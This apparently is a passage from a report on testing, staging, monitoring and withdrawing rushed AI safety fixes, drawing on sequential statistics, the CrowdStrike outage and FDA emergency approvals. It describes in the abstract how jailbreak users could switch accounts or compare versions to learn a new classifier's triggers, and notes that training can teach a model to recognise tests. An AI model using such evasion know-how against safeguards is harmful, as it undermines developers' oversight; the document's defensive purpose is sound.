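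Technology companies already use these methods. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) develops p-values for A/B tests that people monitor continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service at Adobe that uses confidence sequences. In tests at Netflix, Lindon and colleagues took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing and about 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

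An AI developer could detect a jump in refusals almost as quickly, but not harms that take days to appear. None of these methods helps if the developer measures the wrong thing. For example, a confidence sequence for thumbs-up ratings would only have made OpenAI more certain, sooner, that users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Counting rare harms

Rare harms need a different calculation because nearly every request ends without one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tests of language models, where a run of failures can end a test before a rare success appears. The paper describes software that applies a stricter stopping rule when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, by default treating the uncertainty as five times as wide. A similarly strict rule makes sense for a repaired system, since successful attacks should be rare after the fix.

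A developer can compare counts of harmful events between two versions in live use. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops this approach for software errors. Suppose the invented company puts 1% of its users on the new version and keeps another 1% on the old one for comparison. If the fix makes no difference, each report of serious harm is equally likely to come from either group.

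To check whether the fix has doubled the rate of harm, the company starts a score at 1. It multiplies the score by 4/3 for each report from the new group and by 2/3 for each report from the old one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. Eleven reports would be enough to trigger the alarm if they were the first to arrive and all came from the new group. If the rate really has doubled, it will take a little over 50 reports on average.

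Each group makes about 1.5 million requests a day. If the old version produces one such report per 100,000 requests, the company would typically detect a doubling in a little over a day. At one report per ten million requests, detecting a doubling would take nearly four months. A staged release can therefore detect fairly rare harms but not the rarest ones.

| Test | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
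| Offline attacks on a fix | Wald's test | Results arrive one at a time, and the company can define good and bad block rates |
| Live A/B test with scheduled reviews | Group sequential design | People can weigh the results alongside complaints and other evidence |
| Live A/B test with automatic stopping | Confidence sequence | Software can check continuously |
| Rare harms in live use | Sequential count of events | Only harmful events, not the many ordinary requests, move the score |

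### A staged release, step by step

The hypothetical company can begin with a shadow deployment, running its new classifier while the old one still decides what to block. Its thirty million users each make five requests a day, which comes to about six million requests an hour, so even a small sample from one hour would give a good estimate of the change in refusals.

Silent running is harder with a new system prompt or new weights than with a classifier, because the company has to generate and discard a second answer to each sampled request and can't observe how the conversation would have continued after that answer. Even with a classifier, the company learns nothing about how people react to being blocked. For example, an attacker who never sees the new classifier's decision has no reason to try something else.

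The company then gives the fix to a small share of users, in what software developers call a canary test. Lindon and colleagues assign users at random either to the new version or to a comparison group on the old one. Volunteers, though easier to recruit, may use the product differently from everyone else.

Before releasing the fix to any users, the company should write down what would make it widen, pause or reverse the release. GitLab's *Rollout Plan Process for Development* asks teams to record the result they expect, the signs of failure, what they will measure and how to undo the change. The invented company might require that the form stay blocked in every product, refusals rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and complaints about unanswered poisoning questions not increase.

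At Netflix, the average delay can stay the same while the longest delays get worse, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of delays. In the same way, a developer could check refusals separately for medical questions, languages other than English and business customers.

A test with very little data seldom raises an alarm, so the absence of one is not enough to justify widening the release. Netflix's method also lets developers set a tolerance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. A test can end in approval only when the data make a larger difference unlikely.

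If the checks succeed, the company might widen the release from 1% of users to 10%, then half, then everyone. Each stage needs to last long enough for problems to appear. A one-hour stage at midday in Europe would include few users in California, and a fault that develops over a long conversation will not show up in the first five minutes.

Rollback should be automatic for failures that software can detect. Microsoft's guidance on deployment mentions feature flags, which turn part of a product on or off without a new release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a statistical rule for withdrawing an AI system. The operator sets the highest acceptable rate of unsafe events and keeps a running score that tests this limit against a range of higher rates, so it doesn't have to guess how bad a failure would be. The operator withdraws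 the system if the score reaches 100. If the rate never exceeds the limit, the chance of withdrawal is at most 1%.

The guarantee on false alarms holds even when one event makes another more likely. But an attacker who keeps unsafe events below the chosen rate may never trigger the rule, and a single success could cause serious harm. For the factory form, the company would want one confirmed recipe to trigger a response without waiting for any score.

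Rolling back the classifier would reopen the jailbreak, so the automatic response should switch off form-filling too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, skipped staged release for one kind of update and crashed Windows computers around the world. Its program Falcon watches customers' machines for attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It sent files of new detection rules without those stages so that Falcon could respond quickly to new threats.

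According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out one such file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

CrowdStrike described the update as part of "regular operations", meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The company had built a fast release route for urgent threats but also used it for routine updates like this one. An AI developer with a fast route for safety fixes could easily start using it for routine changes too, because it is quicker.

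CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. In every test, and in the first rules that customers received, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. When one of the July rules specified a value for that field, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

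Several checks could have prevented this. The company's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with the wildcard. A separate program that validated new rules was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type in March using one sample rule, but did not run that test on each later rule. Falcon did not check whether a value existed before trying to read it.

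CrowdStrike was also confident because four earlier releases of such rules had worked. These were poor evidence because none had used the faulty field. Even four comparable successes would not have shown much, since a process that fails one time in five has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row. An AI developer's last four successful classifier updates are likewise weak evidence that a fifth will work if it does something new.

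After the crash, CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields and made Falcon verify that a value exists before reading it. It wrote tests that put a specific value in every field, and began testing each new rule before release. It also began releasing rule files in stages, starting with a canary test and moving to larger and larger groups. Each stage allowed time to collect data, and CrowdStrike would roll back the release if problems appeared. It gave customers more control over when and where they received the files, and two outside firms began reviewing the code.

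A canary test would probably have caught this fault within minutes, because crashed computers are easy to notice. A classifier that lets a reworded jailbreak through causes no such disruption, so a developer has to keep attacking the new version during each stage of the release. Letting customers choose when to update also works badly for AI safety fixes, because someone using a jailbreak would want to postpone the update.

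### Protecting users who don't have the fix yet

Releasing a safety fix in stages leaves users outside the first stage exposed to the original fault. Staged release of most new features doesn't have this drawback, because a user who waits a day for a new button loses very little.

Suppose the invented company gives its fix to 1% of users for one hour, 10% for three hours and half for eight hours before releasing it to everyone. If the fix works and the fault affects each user separately, as sycophancy does, the fault would do as much harm in those 12 hours as in 7.7 hours with no fix. That is less harm than if the company held the fix back for 12 hours of testing, but more than if it released the fix to everyone immediately.

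When the fix is for a jailbreak, the stages protect even fewer people, because an attacker can switch accounts. When 90% of accounts have the fix, someone with ten randomly assigned accounts still has a 65% chance that at least one lacks it. Until the last stage, a determined attacker may be able to use the jailbreak almost as easily as before.

Attackers can also learn from the difference between versions. Someone who sends the same prompt from two accounts and gets an answer from only one has probably found something that the new classifier recognises. By changing a few words at a time, they can work out what triggers it and adapt the attack before the fix reaches everyone. Keeping each account on one version throughout the release would slow this comparison, but it wouldn't stop someone with several accounts.

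The company could give the fix first to the accounts most likely to misuse the jailbreak, such as new accounts and those that have already sent something like the form. This would protect more people sooner. But these accounts differ from the rest, so their refusal rate would be a poor guide to the fix's effect on ordinary users. The company would still need a randomised comparison among everyone else.

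Where the product allows it, a better approach is to restrict the feature for everyone and then restore it in stages. The invented company would switch off form-filling on Tuesday afternoon, then turn it back on with the new classifier for 1% of users, then 10%, then half. Everyone else would lose a convenience for a day or two instead of being left with the jailbreak. If the classifier missed a version of the attack, only accounts with form-filling restored could use that version.

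Attackers would then look for accounts in the first stage instead of outside it. The company could make that harder by choosing the first 1% at random from accounts more than a year old, since an attacker can't create one of those on the day of the release.

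## What did medicine learn from approving products on less evidence?

Even in a staged release, someone must first decide that the fix is good enough for its first users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made similar decisions about medical products for decades, under laws that let it accept less evidence than usual in some circumstances. In 2020, it made three such decisions within months of one another. It allowed the use of a drug that didn't work, many unreliable tests, and a vaccine that had prevented 95% of cases in its trial.

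### The legal test for emergency use

An emergency use authorisation (EUA) allows people to use a medical product that the FDA has not approved, or to use an approved one for a new purpose. The health secretary must first declare that an actual or potential emergency justifies it. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) then lists four conditions:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
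- It is reasonable to believe, from all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Ordinary approval of a drug requires "substantial evidence" that it works, from adequate and well-controlled studies. An emergency use authorisation (EUA) requires only that the drug "may be effective", and the FDA can consider animal studies, laboratory experiments and reports on patients without a comparison group. The law sets no minimum success rate or number of patients. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 COVID-19 authorisations by March 8, 2021, for products including ventilators, tests and vaccines, and note that the kinds of evidence supporting them varied.

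Under the weaker standard, health workers must be told what remains unknown about the product, usually in a short fact sheet, and the FDA must review each authorisation periodically. The FDA can act within hours or days, but only if it has already looked at the data, so it encourages companies to send their evidence before an emergency begins.

If AI fixes had to meet the same test, the fourth condition would often decide whether a fix could be deployed early. The company with the factory form can switch off form-filling, which needs almost no testing and ends the danger. While that alternative is adequate, the company couldn't justify deploying a half-tested classifier as an emergency measure. It could if the jailbreak also worked in ordinary conversation, because the only restriction left might be suspending the whole assistant.

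### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. Doctors were already prescribing them widely, and President Donald Trump had repeatedly promoted them, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

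The FDA had little evidence when it authorised the drugs. The FDA (2020) lists that evidence in a memo explaining why it later revoked the authorisation: laboratory experiments in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China that did not specify its comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients. In the survey, the amount of virus fell faster in treated patients than in others, but the researchers had not assigned patients to the two groups at random. The FDA relied on the amount of virus as a surrogate measure. In other viral illnesses, a fall had sometimes predicted recovery.

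The case for authorising the drug failed within 79 days. FDA pharmacologists rechecked the papers behind the original dose calculation and found that those papers had compared the wrong concentrations. At the authorised doses, the lungs would contain far too little free drug to stop the virus, and a large enough dose would be toxic. Much of this reanalysis needed no new patients, so the agency might have caught the problem in March.

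New trials then left no support for hydroxychloroquine. In a randomised trial of 150 patients, those given the drug cleared the virus no faster than those who weren't. In RECOVERY, a British trial, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been chance, but the result made any worthwhile reduction in deaths very unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15.

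Doctors learned almost nothing from the authorisation itself. By late May, the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile but had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of them had died, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or made no difference. The FDA also had 109 reports of serious heart problems in people who had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for COVID-19, 25 of them fatal. It couldn't tell how common such problems were because it didn't know how many people had taken the drugs.

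The RECOVERY trial took less than three months to answer the question because it assigned treatments at random and counted deaths. It ran while the drug was in wide use elsewhere, so urgency was no reason to go without a comparison group.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests check blood for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA said it would not object if companies sold them without an emergency use authorization, as long as each company validated its own test, notified the agency and labelled the test properly. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by Shah and Shuren, gives two reasons. The tests were not meant to diagnose current infections, so errors seemed less dangerous, and scientists needed them to find out how far the virus had spread.

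By the end of April 2020, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them. Only 12 had been through a review for emergency use authorization when the FDA changed its policy on May 4. It gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization and published minimum levels of accuracy.

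The FDA had also arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the products independently. By early 2021, the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. *FDA Oversight of COVID-19 Tests*, by the congressional watchdog GAO, reports that the agency had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list by the end of July 2021, some for serious faults and others because the manufacturer had not applied in time. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) describes an article in which two senior officials admitted the mistake and said the agency wouldn't repeat it.

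The independent check could be small and still catch bad tests before release. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reports that the institute's standard panel had 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without. A test with a 15% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 12 of the 80 negative samples, enough to notice easily. A panel of that size cannot distinguish a very good test from an excellent one. An outside tester could check AI fixes with a similar panel of harmful and harmless prompts, as long as developers never saw the prompts and so could not train on them.

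Even a fairly accurate antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose a test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly reports an infection in 5% of people who never had one. If 200 people in a town of 10,000 have been infected, testing everyone finds 180 of them and also gives 490 false positives, so only about 27% of the positive results are correct. A safety classifier has the same problem, because harmful requests are even rarer. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

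The FDA had already been too slow with diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection. In February 2020, the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and for weeks many laboratories could not get it to work. On February 29, the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests and apply for authorisation within 15 business days. It later examined 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found design or validation problems in 82.

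A flawed diagnostic test may still be better than none when an epidemic is doubling every few days. The inspector general's office says that the effect on public health remains unclear. Delay also did harm. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA*, a think-tank paper critical of the agency, cites an estimate that rapid home tests could have averted 117,000 deaths if people had been able to get them from June to December 2020. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have acted on their results, but it is large enough that we can't conclude a fast release was wrong from a count of faulty products alone.

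The two policies also dealt with mistakes differently. Laboratories with a diagnostic test had to show the FDA their data within three weeks, while the March policy never required a company with an antibody test to do so.

### The vaccine threshold

The FDA set a minimum efficacy for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone had efficacy results. In a placebo-controlled trial, a vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. The FDA published this minimum for ordinary approval in June 2020 and applied it to emergency use in October.

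A vaccine can meet the minimum for estimated efficacy and still fail the minimum for the lower confidence limit. If 5 vaccinated people and 12 in an equally large placebo group fell ill, the estimated efficacy would be 58%, but the trial would be too small to rule out that the vaccine was useless. With 50 cases against 100, the estimate would be exactly 50% and the lower limit just under 30%, so the vaccine would narrowly fail. An AI developer could write a similar rule for a fix, requiring a measured block rate of at least 99% and 95% confidence that the true rate is above 97%. A fix that blocked 297 of 300 independent attempts would pass, but one that blocked 99 of 100 would fail despite having the same measured rate.

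*Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020) explains why the FDA wanted vaccines to meet a minimum level of effectiveness. A weak vaccine could do more harm than good, because people who felt protected might take fewer precautions and because it could interfere with trials of better vaccines. Later vaccines might also win approval by being only slightly worse than the first, so quality could slip with each approval. The risk of approving a weak vaccine by luck also grew with the number of candidates. An engineer who tries ten classifiers and ships the one that scores best runs the same risk of choosing a weak one by luck.

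The FDA also required trials to count infections or illness. It refused to accept antibody levels as a surrogate measure because nobody yet knew what level protected people.

The FDA also required at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Krause and Gruber, who worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explain in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that side effects plausibly linked to vaccines usually begin within six weeks. Two months left time to notice and investigate them, and gave a first indication of whether protection was fading. The FDA generally wanted at least six months of safety data for full approval, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing.

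The agency set this rule under political pressure. According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), it published the guidance amid reports that the White House had blocked it. Hours earlier, it had disclosed some of the same advice in documents for a public meeting. Once the criteria were public, anyone could see whether a vaccine had met them, so they would have been hard to relax quietly.

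Pfizer and BioNTech applied on November 20. FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) describes a trial of about 44,000 people in which 8 vaccinated participants and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the efficacy was about 1 − 8 ÷ 162, or 95%. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review, gives a confidence interval of 90.3% to 97.6%, far above the minimum. The FDA authorised the vaccine on December 11.

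Even this trial could not rule out rare side effects. About 19,000 people in the main safety analysis had received the vaccine, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect as many as one person in 6,300. The FDA accepted that uncertainty because the benefit was large and well established, and it required continued monitoring.

The FDA wanted vaccine trials to keep their placebo groups after authorisation, to learn how long protection lasted. But most placebo recipients chose to get vaccinated within months, which ended the comparison. A developer that releases a fix to everyone also loses its comparison group, so before release it should collect any evidence that requires one.

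### What separated the good decisions from the bad

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Antibody tests | Pfizer vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at release | Laboratory work and small, uncontrolled or poorly controlled studies | The manufacturer's own checks | Randomised trial of about 44,000 people |
| Main measure | Amount of virus | Accuracy, as the manufacturer reported it | Cases of COVID-19 |
| Published pass mark | None | None until May 2020 | At least 50% efficacy, lower limit above 30%, median follow-up of two months |
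| Review before release | FDA | None required | FDA and a public meeting of outside advisers |
| Result | Revoked after 79 days | 268 tests removed by July 2021 | Full approval in August 2021 |

The comparison makes the vaccine rule look somewhat better than it should. A vaccine that prevents 95% of cases would have passed almost any test, so its success doesn't show that 50% was the right minimum or that two months was the right wait. The rule would have mattered most for a mediocre vaccine. The FDA also had about nine months to plan for vaccines, but only weeks for the other two.

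But the vaccine decision was better regardless of how it turned out, because the FDA counted the outcome that mattered, set the pass mark before anyone knew who would benefit from it, and had someone other than the manufacturer examine the data. A developer can do all three in an afternoon, on a much smaller scale. For the factory form, that would mean asking a chemist whether the answers contain a workable recipe, writing down the required result before running the test, and giving the final decision to someone who did not build the fix.

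The FDA also set its standard of evidence according to who would bear the risk. Hydroxychloroquine went to people already in hospital, while the vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, most of whom might never have become seriously ill. A fix limited to accounts that have already sent something like the form is closer to the hydroxychloroquine case, while a change to the model's weights is closer to the vaccine because it affects everyone.

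A pass mark also needs a review date. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* links to a later report that the FDA had dropped the 50% minimum and asked companies to justify their own targets. The minimum made sense when there was no vaccine, but it was less useful once there were several good ones.

Preparation also saved time. The FDA gave test developers templates that set out which experiments to run, and most developers found them helpful. But the agency had to write the templates during the emergency, and it had revised one of them six times by the end of May 2020. It first accepted results from contrived samples, which laboratories make themselves, because patient samples were scarce. It later asked for patient samples, and some developers had to repeat their experiments. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a fix on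 jailbreaks written by a language model. Those jailbreaks provide reasonable evidence on the first day, but the developer should plan to replace them with real attempts as people make them.

### Accelerated approval and surrogate measures

The FDA has a longer record of relying on surrogate measures outside emergencies. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it introduced accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

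This concession is narrower than an EUA because the company still needs strong evidence that the drug changes the surrogate measure. It remains uncertain whether that change helps patients.

A surrogate measure sometimes does predict whether patients will benefit. Drugs that reduce the amount of HIV in the blood keep people alive, and the FDA came to accept that measure for ordinary approval. But the amount of virus in COVID-19 patients misled the agency about hydroxychloroquine. A surrogate that works for one disease and one kind of treatment may fail for another. Similarly, a block rate may be a good guide to how well a classifier that reads each request works, but a poor guide to the effect of further training, which can teach a model to recognise tests.

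A surrogate can even improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs had probably killed dozens of people in the trial.

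Trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit have often been late or disappointing. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn by their makers or the FDA, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses. The FDA had based some regular approvals on another surrogate measure, such as how long a tumour took to grow.

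In a separate report in 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 applications with accelerated approval since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. About a third of those trials were past their original completion dates, and one was nearly 12 years late.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a drug can stay on sale after its evidence has failed. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. In the supporting trial, about 37% of treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The hope was that later births would mean healthier babies.

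The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, enrolled about 1,700 women and found almost no difference in births before 35 weeks (11.0% with the drug and 11.5% without) or in serious problems among the babies. FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, the company contested the proposal, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023. The drug had been available for 12 years, the last four after the larger trial had found no benefit.

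Releasing the drug made it harder to find out whether it worked. The confirmatory trial had begun before approval, but it recruited slowly in the United States, where doctors already recommended the treatment and few women wanted to risk a placebo. Most participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The law cannot make patients join a trial, and it is too recent for its effect on long-term results to be clear.

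An AI developer can apply the same reforms to a rushed fix in days. If the invented company releases a classifier on Tuesday evening because it blocks the known prompt, the block rate on that prompt is its surrogate measure. By then, the company should have started the slower tests, such as a skilled attack and a chemist's review of the answers, and set a date for the results. It should also decide in advance what happens if they are late. Makena stayed on sale by default while its maker and the FDA argued, but for the classifier the better default would be to switch form-filling off again.

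### Update plans approved in advance

The 2022 law also gave the FDA explicit power to approve a medical device together with some of its future changes. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. These plans suit AI devices, which developers often want to retrain after release.

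In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe the specific changes they expect to make. It also asks for a protocol covering the data they will use, how they will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how they will deliver the update. Finally, it asks them to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might interact.

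Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from those machines. The plan might require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a protected set of scans, with no loss of accuracy for any age group. The company can release the new version only if it passes, but can do so that same day. A version meant to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

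Agreeing in advance on the evidence a change will need is probably the most useful of the FDA's methods for AI fixes, because the slow argument about evidence happens when nobody is in a hurry. A developer can expect that it will sometimes have to retrain a classifier on variants of a reported attack, even though it cannot predict the next jailbreak. The plan could set the number of attempts, the kinds of attack the developer must keep out of training, the highest acceptable rise in refusals and the person who signs the release, so that the engineer would only have to run the tests when a fix is needed.

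The scope has to be narrow, because a fast route that has worked before can fail when an update does something new, as happened with CrowdStrike. A plan for retraining a classifier should exclude new weights for the main model and any new way of connecting the classifier to other software. It should also exclude changes that loosen a safeguard, since those are rarely urgent.

### Where the analogy breaks down

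A developer can usually withdraw a classifier within minutes, while the FDA took 79 days to reverse a decision on hydroxychloroquine and could not remove the drug from patients who had already taken it. A developer can also collect evidence faster. The invented company can measure a change in refusals within the hour, while Pfizer's trial needed months and tens of thousands of people to collect 170 cases of COVID-19. These are good reasons for a developer to accept less evidence before release than a drug regulator would, at least for a fix that is easy to undo.

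Medicine's lessons apply less well to the harm that the fix is meant to stop. Successful jailbreaks are rare and the developer may not see them, so millions of ordinary requests provide little evidence about them. Attackers also adapt to a fix much faster than the coronavirus evolved, so a 95% success rate in testing predicts a classifier's later performance less well than a vaccine's.

Medical products also spread slowly enough for people to intervene. A factory has to make each dose, and a doctor or nurse decides whether a particular patient should have it. A new classifier can reach thirty million users at once, without anyone deciding whether each user should have it. Developers can restore some of that delay if they choose to release the classifier in stages.

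Consent works differently as well. Someone offered a vaccine under an EUA could read the fact sheet and refuse, and would mostly bear the consequences of either choice. The factory-form fix protects potential victims of the gas, who may never have used the assistant, while its drawbacks fall on customers whose harmless questions go unanswered. The company can't let users decline the fix, but it could publish a similar fact sheet covering what it had tested, what it didn't yet know and how to report a wrongly blocked request.

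The largest difference from medicine is that AI fixes usually have no independent approver. Pfizer needed regulators to authorise its vaccine, but a company that builds a classifier normally decides for itself whether it is good enough. The antibody tests show the risk of this, since their manufacturers had also checked their own products.

Requiring approval does not guarantee a good decision. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on weak evidence. Approval can also be slow. GAO found that the FDA's average time to decide on a COVID-19 test rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days by December 2021, even though the agency had tripled its staff for the work by March 2021. An urgent fix cannot wait that long, so an outside body would do better to approve a developer's plan in advance and check afterwards whether the developer had followed it.

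## How is a fix watched after release, and when is it withdrawn?

A developer that releases a fix before fully testing it has to collect the missing evidence while people use it. In the earlier worked example, a fix needed only a 17% chance of working to be worth releasing if the developer would catch a failure within two days, but a 75% chance if that would take 30 days. A developer that relies on the 17% figure has to be able to catch failures within two days.

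### What to settle before release

Every rushed fix needs an owner who monitors it and can withdraw it at any hour without calling a meeting. The EU's Code of Practice applies a similar idea across a whole company, dividing responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). For a single fix, the most useful part is keeping ownership separate from assurance. The engineer who built the classifier can own it, but someone else should judge whether it works.

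The company also has to choose its measures in advance. Any large service produces hundreds of graphs, and someone who wants to keep a fix can usually find one that looks good. Each measure needs a trigger, and the fix needs an expiry date. For the factory form, the plan might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| What the company watches | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers confirmed by a chemist | One, in any product | Switch off form-filling |
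| Nightly replay of the form and its variants | Block rate below 97% | Call the owner, who decides within an hour |
| Refusals of questions about household chemicals | Twice the earlier rate | Restore the old classifier and switch off form-filling |
| The monitoring system | No data for 12 hours | Switch off form-filling |
| The calendar | 14 days after release | Switch off form-filling unless the slower tests have passed |

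The monitoring system needs its own trigger because a broken monitor reports no failures, just as a working fix would.

### How medicine watches its products

Drug regulators rely heavily on reports of suspected side effects. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on those they receive, but doctors and patients generally report only if they choose to. These reports can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for, but they can't show how common those effects are. A regulator with 20 reports of seizures doesn't know how many other seizures went unreported, and may not know how many people took the drug.

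Disproportionality analysis partly avoids this problem by comparing reports with other reports. For example, seizures might make up a larger share of the reports about a new drug than of those about other drugs.

| | Seizure reports | Other reports | Share that are seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |

The ratio of the two shares is 4. Analysts often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 4 does not mean the drug quadruples the risk of seizures, since doctors may be giving it mainly to people with epilepsy. Unrelated reports can also hide a problem. If news coverage prompted another 4,000 reports of rashes from the new drug, the seizure share would fall to 0.4% even though the number of seizure reports had not changed.

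The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network run by the CDC and healthcare organisations, can use health records to count both the people vaccinated (the missing denominator) and those who later fell ill. It checks the data repeatedly as they arrive, using the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

Wald's original test requires investigators to say in advance how large an increase in risk they are looking for. MaxSPRT uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. If investigators expected μ cases by a given date and have seen c, and c is larger, the score is

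μ − c + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

If c is no larger than μ, the score is zero. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that investigators set a critical value before they start, based on how many checks and how much data they expect. They declare a signal, meaning a result that needs investigation, as soon as the score exceeds that value.

Suppose they plan to continue until the expected number of cases reaches ten. The critical value is then about 3.5 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. When four cases are expected, ten observed cases score 3.2 and eleven score 4.1, so the eleventh triggers the signal. A single test at the same 5% level would have needed only nine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used MaxSPRT every month to compare rates of illness after vaccination with earlier rates.

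The comparison fails if the earlier rate is wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's developers tested their method on an old whooping cough vaccine that they knew caused more seizures than its replacement. The data showed the opposite because recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, probably as the network got better at collecting data. An AI company could make the same mistake if it improved its logging in the week it released a fix.

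The method also assumes that old data stay the same, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". A developer breaks it by regrading last week's conversations with a better grader and continuing the same test.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021. On April 13, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing its use after six recipients developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines and Evaluation of Particulate Vaccine Delivery* reports that people in the United States had received more than 6.8 million doses by April 12. Six cases among so many people stood out because the combination is extremely rare, and because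 doctors in Europe had seen similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

These cases came from the national system that collects reports of side effects, not from the Datalink. The Datalink had better statistics, but it covers only about 3% of Americans, so with a proportionate share of the doses it would probably have included none of the six.

On April 20, the European Medicines Agency reported a possible link between the vaccine and the clots. *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* counts eight severe cases among 7 million vaccinated Americans, one of them fatal. The US pause ended on April 23, after ten days. The CDC's advisers continued to recommend the vaccine for adults, now with a warning about clots (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*).

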